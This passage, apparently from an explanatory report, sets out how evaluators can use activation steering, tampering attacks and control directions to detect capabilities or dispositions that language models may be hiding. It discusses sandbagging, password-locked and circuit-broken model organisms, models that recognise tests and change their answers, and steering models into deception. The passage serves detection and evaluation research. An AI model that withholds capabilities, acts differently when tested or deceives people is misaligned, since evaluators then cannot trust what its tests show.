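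Adding tampering results to prompt-attack results only modestly improved predictions of the strongest prompt attack's success, from a correlation of 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. Che and colleagues also attacked nine chat models, eight tuned to refuse harmful requests and one tuned to comply with them. The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of the same five prompt attacks, but it did correlate with the success of a private multi-turn attack. Nine models are too few to conclude much either way. If a capability appears under steering, it is therefore more likely that some prompt would elicit it, but nobody can yet say how much more likely.

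### Open weights and closed interfaces

If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can add the same vector the evaluator used. The steered result then shows what somebody could do with the model, so it hardly matters whether a prompt would also work. The attack may even take less computation than searching for a prompt. In Che and colleagues' experiments, each activation attack took 600 forward passes, while the gradient-guided prompt searches took at least 2,560.

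Developers have not always tested their models against tampering. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include it. *TamperBench* (2026) says there was no standard way to measure how well a model resists tampering, and proposes one. The benchmark covers attacks on weights and activations, tries many settings for each combination of attack and model, and scores usefulness as well as safety.

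Open models are also not far behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

If a model is available only through an interface, a capability revealed by steering becomes an immediate risk only when somebody finds a prompt that brings it out. The capability still matters to the developer because a new jailbreak might bring it out or the weights might leak. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model but not steer it, so the evaluator should test what fine-tuning brings out.

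Publishing a model's weights changes less for dispositions than for capabilities. Anyone can steer an open model into deceiving people, which is a misuse risk, but this doesn't show that the model would deceive anyone without steering.

Outside evaluators often can't steer a closed model, because they don't have access to its activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that they need this access to test for behaviour such as deception, since models increasingly recognise tests and change how they respond.

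### A procedure for evaluators

No developer or government institute appears to have published a procedure for testing models by steering. The closest official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It explains how to bring out a model's capabilities with better prompts and settings, but does not cover tests of dispositions or the interpretation of results. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends a baseline, a pilot study and precautions against data leakage. It lists prompts, tools and ways of organising agents as techniques, but not changes to activations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft American guidance on ordinary benchmark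 tests.

Much of this advice applies to steering too. Combined with the evidence on steering, it suggests the following order of work:

1. Write down the capability or disposition under test, who will be able to alter the model after release, and how likely a hidden capability seemed before the test.
2. Divide the questions into three separate sets. The international network suggests two to five questions for exploration, with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The number of questions matters more than the percentage. If there are 200 questions, a quarter of them is only 50, and a score near 50% then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.
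3. Choose the direction, operation, layer and strength on the tuning set. If possible, take the direction from a source that cannot already contain the result, as Hua and colleagues did when they computed theirs before training the behaviour into the model.
4. Record these choices, the scoring rule and the cut-off before looking at the final set. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a general protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance. The small sandbagging experiment *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* fixed its layers and its criteria for a verdict in this way.
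5. Try the procedure on model organisms similar in size to the suspect, with several kinds of lock. Include a circuit-broken one, because a procedure that opens only password locks may miss other kinds.
6. Run the final set on the suspect without steering, with the chosen direction and with control directions of equal strength. Use both random directions and meaningful but unrelated ones. Then apply the chosen direction to control models that lack the trait. According to a summary on gentic.news, a 2026 study of steering against evaluation awareness found that the effect might not be specific to the intended concept.
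7. Let the model write out its answers, and count incoherent or invalid ones as failures.
8. If a capability appears, look for a prompt that brings it out without steering. If no prompt works, fine-tune the suspect on a few correct answers and give a control model the same training, since Taylor and colleagues found that even one demonstration could improve benign models. For a disposition, test the unsteered model in realistic scenarios instead, because fine-tuning could teach it the behaviour.
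9. Report every direction and strength tried, including those that had no effect.

Fine-tuning comes late in this order because it is the strongest way to confirm a capability but can also teach the model one it didn't have. A developer who only wants to know the most a model could do might reasonably start with fine-tuning.

The conclusion depends on which of these steps succeeded:

| Result | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains unknown |
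|---|---|---|
| Steering raises accuracy, the controls stay flat, and a prompt also works | The model has the capability, and users can reach it | Whether the model withheld it deliberately |
| Steering raises accuracy and the controls stay flat, but no prompt works | The model probably has the capability, and anyone with the weights may be able to use it | Whether a better prompt would work |
| The control directions or control models change as much as the suspect | The test has not isolated a hidden capability or disposition | Whether the suspect has one |
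| Nothing changes, and the procedure opened the model organisms | A capability behind a similar lock is less likely | Whether a different kind of lock hides one |
| Nothing changes, and nobody tried the procedure on model organisms | Very little | Whether the procedure could have worked |
| A disposition appears only under steering | There is a hypothesis to test in realistic scenarios | Whether the unsteered model would ever act this way |

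A developer can act on some of these results before resolving what remains unknown. If a capability appears under steering but not under any tested prompt, a developer about to publish the weights already has reason to delay the release or remove the knowledge more thoroughly. If the model will stay behind an interface, the developer has reason to protect the weights and search harder for prompts that elicit the capability.

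How strongly a negative result counts against a hidden capability depends on how often the procedure has opened locks like the one the model might have. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden capability, and assume for illustration that the test has a specificity of 95%. With the 85% sensitivity that Tan and colleagues' grafts achieved on ordinary locks, a negative result lowers that chance to about 2%. With the 58% they achieved when circuit-broken locks were included, it lowers the chance only to about 5%. The evaluator should therefore report which locks the procedure opened and which it did not.
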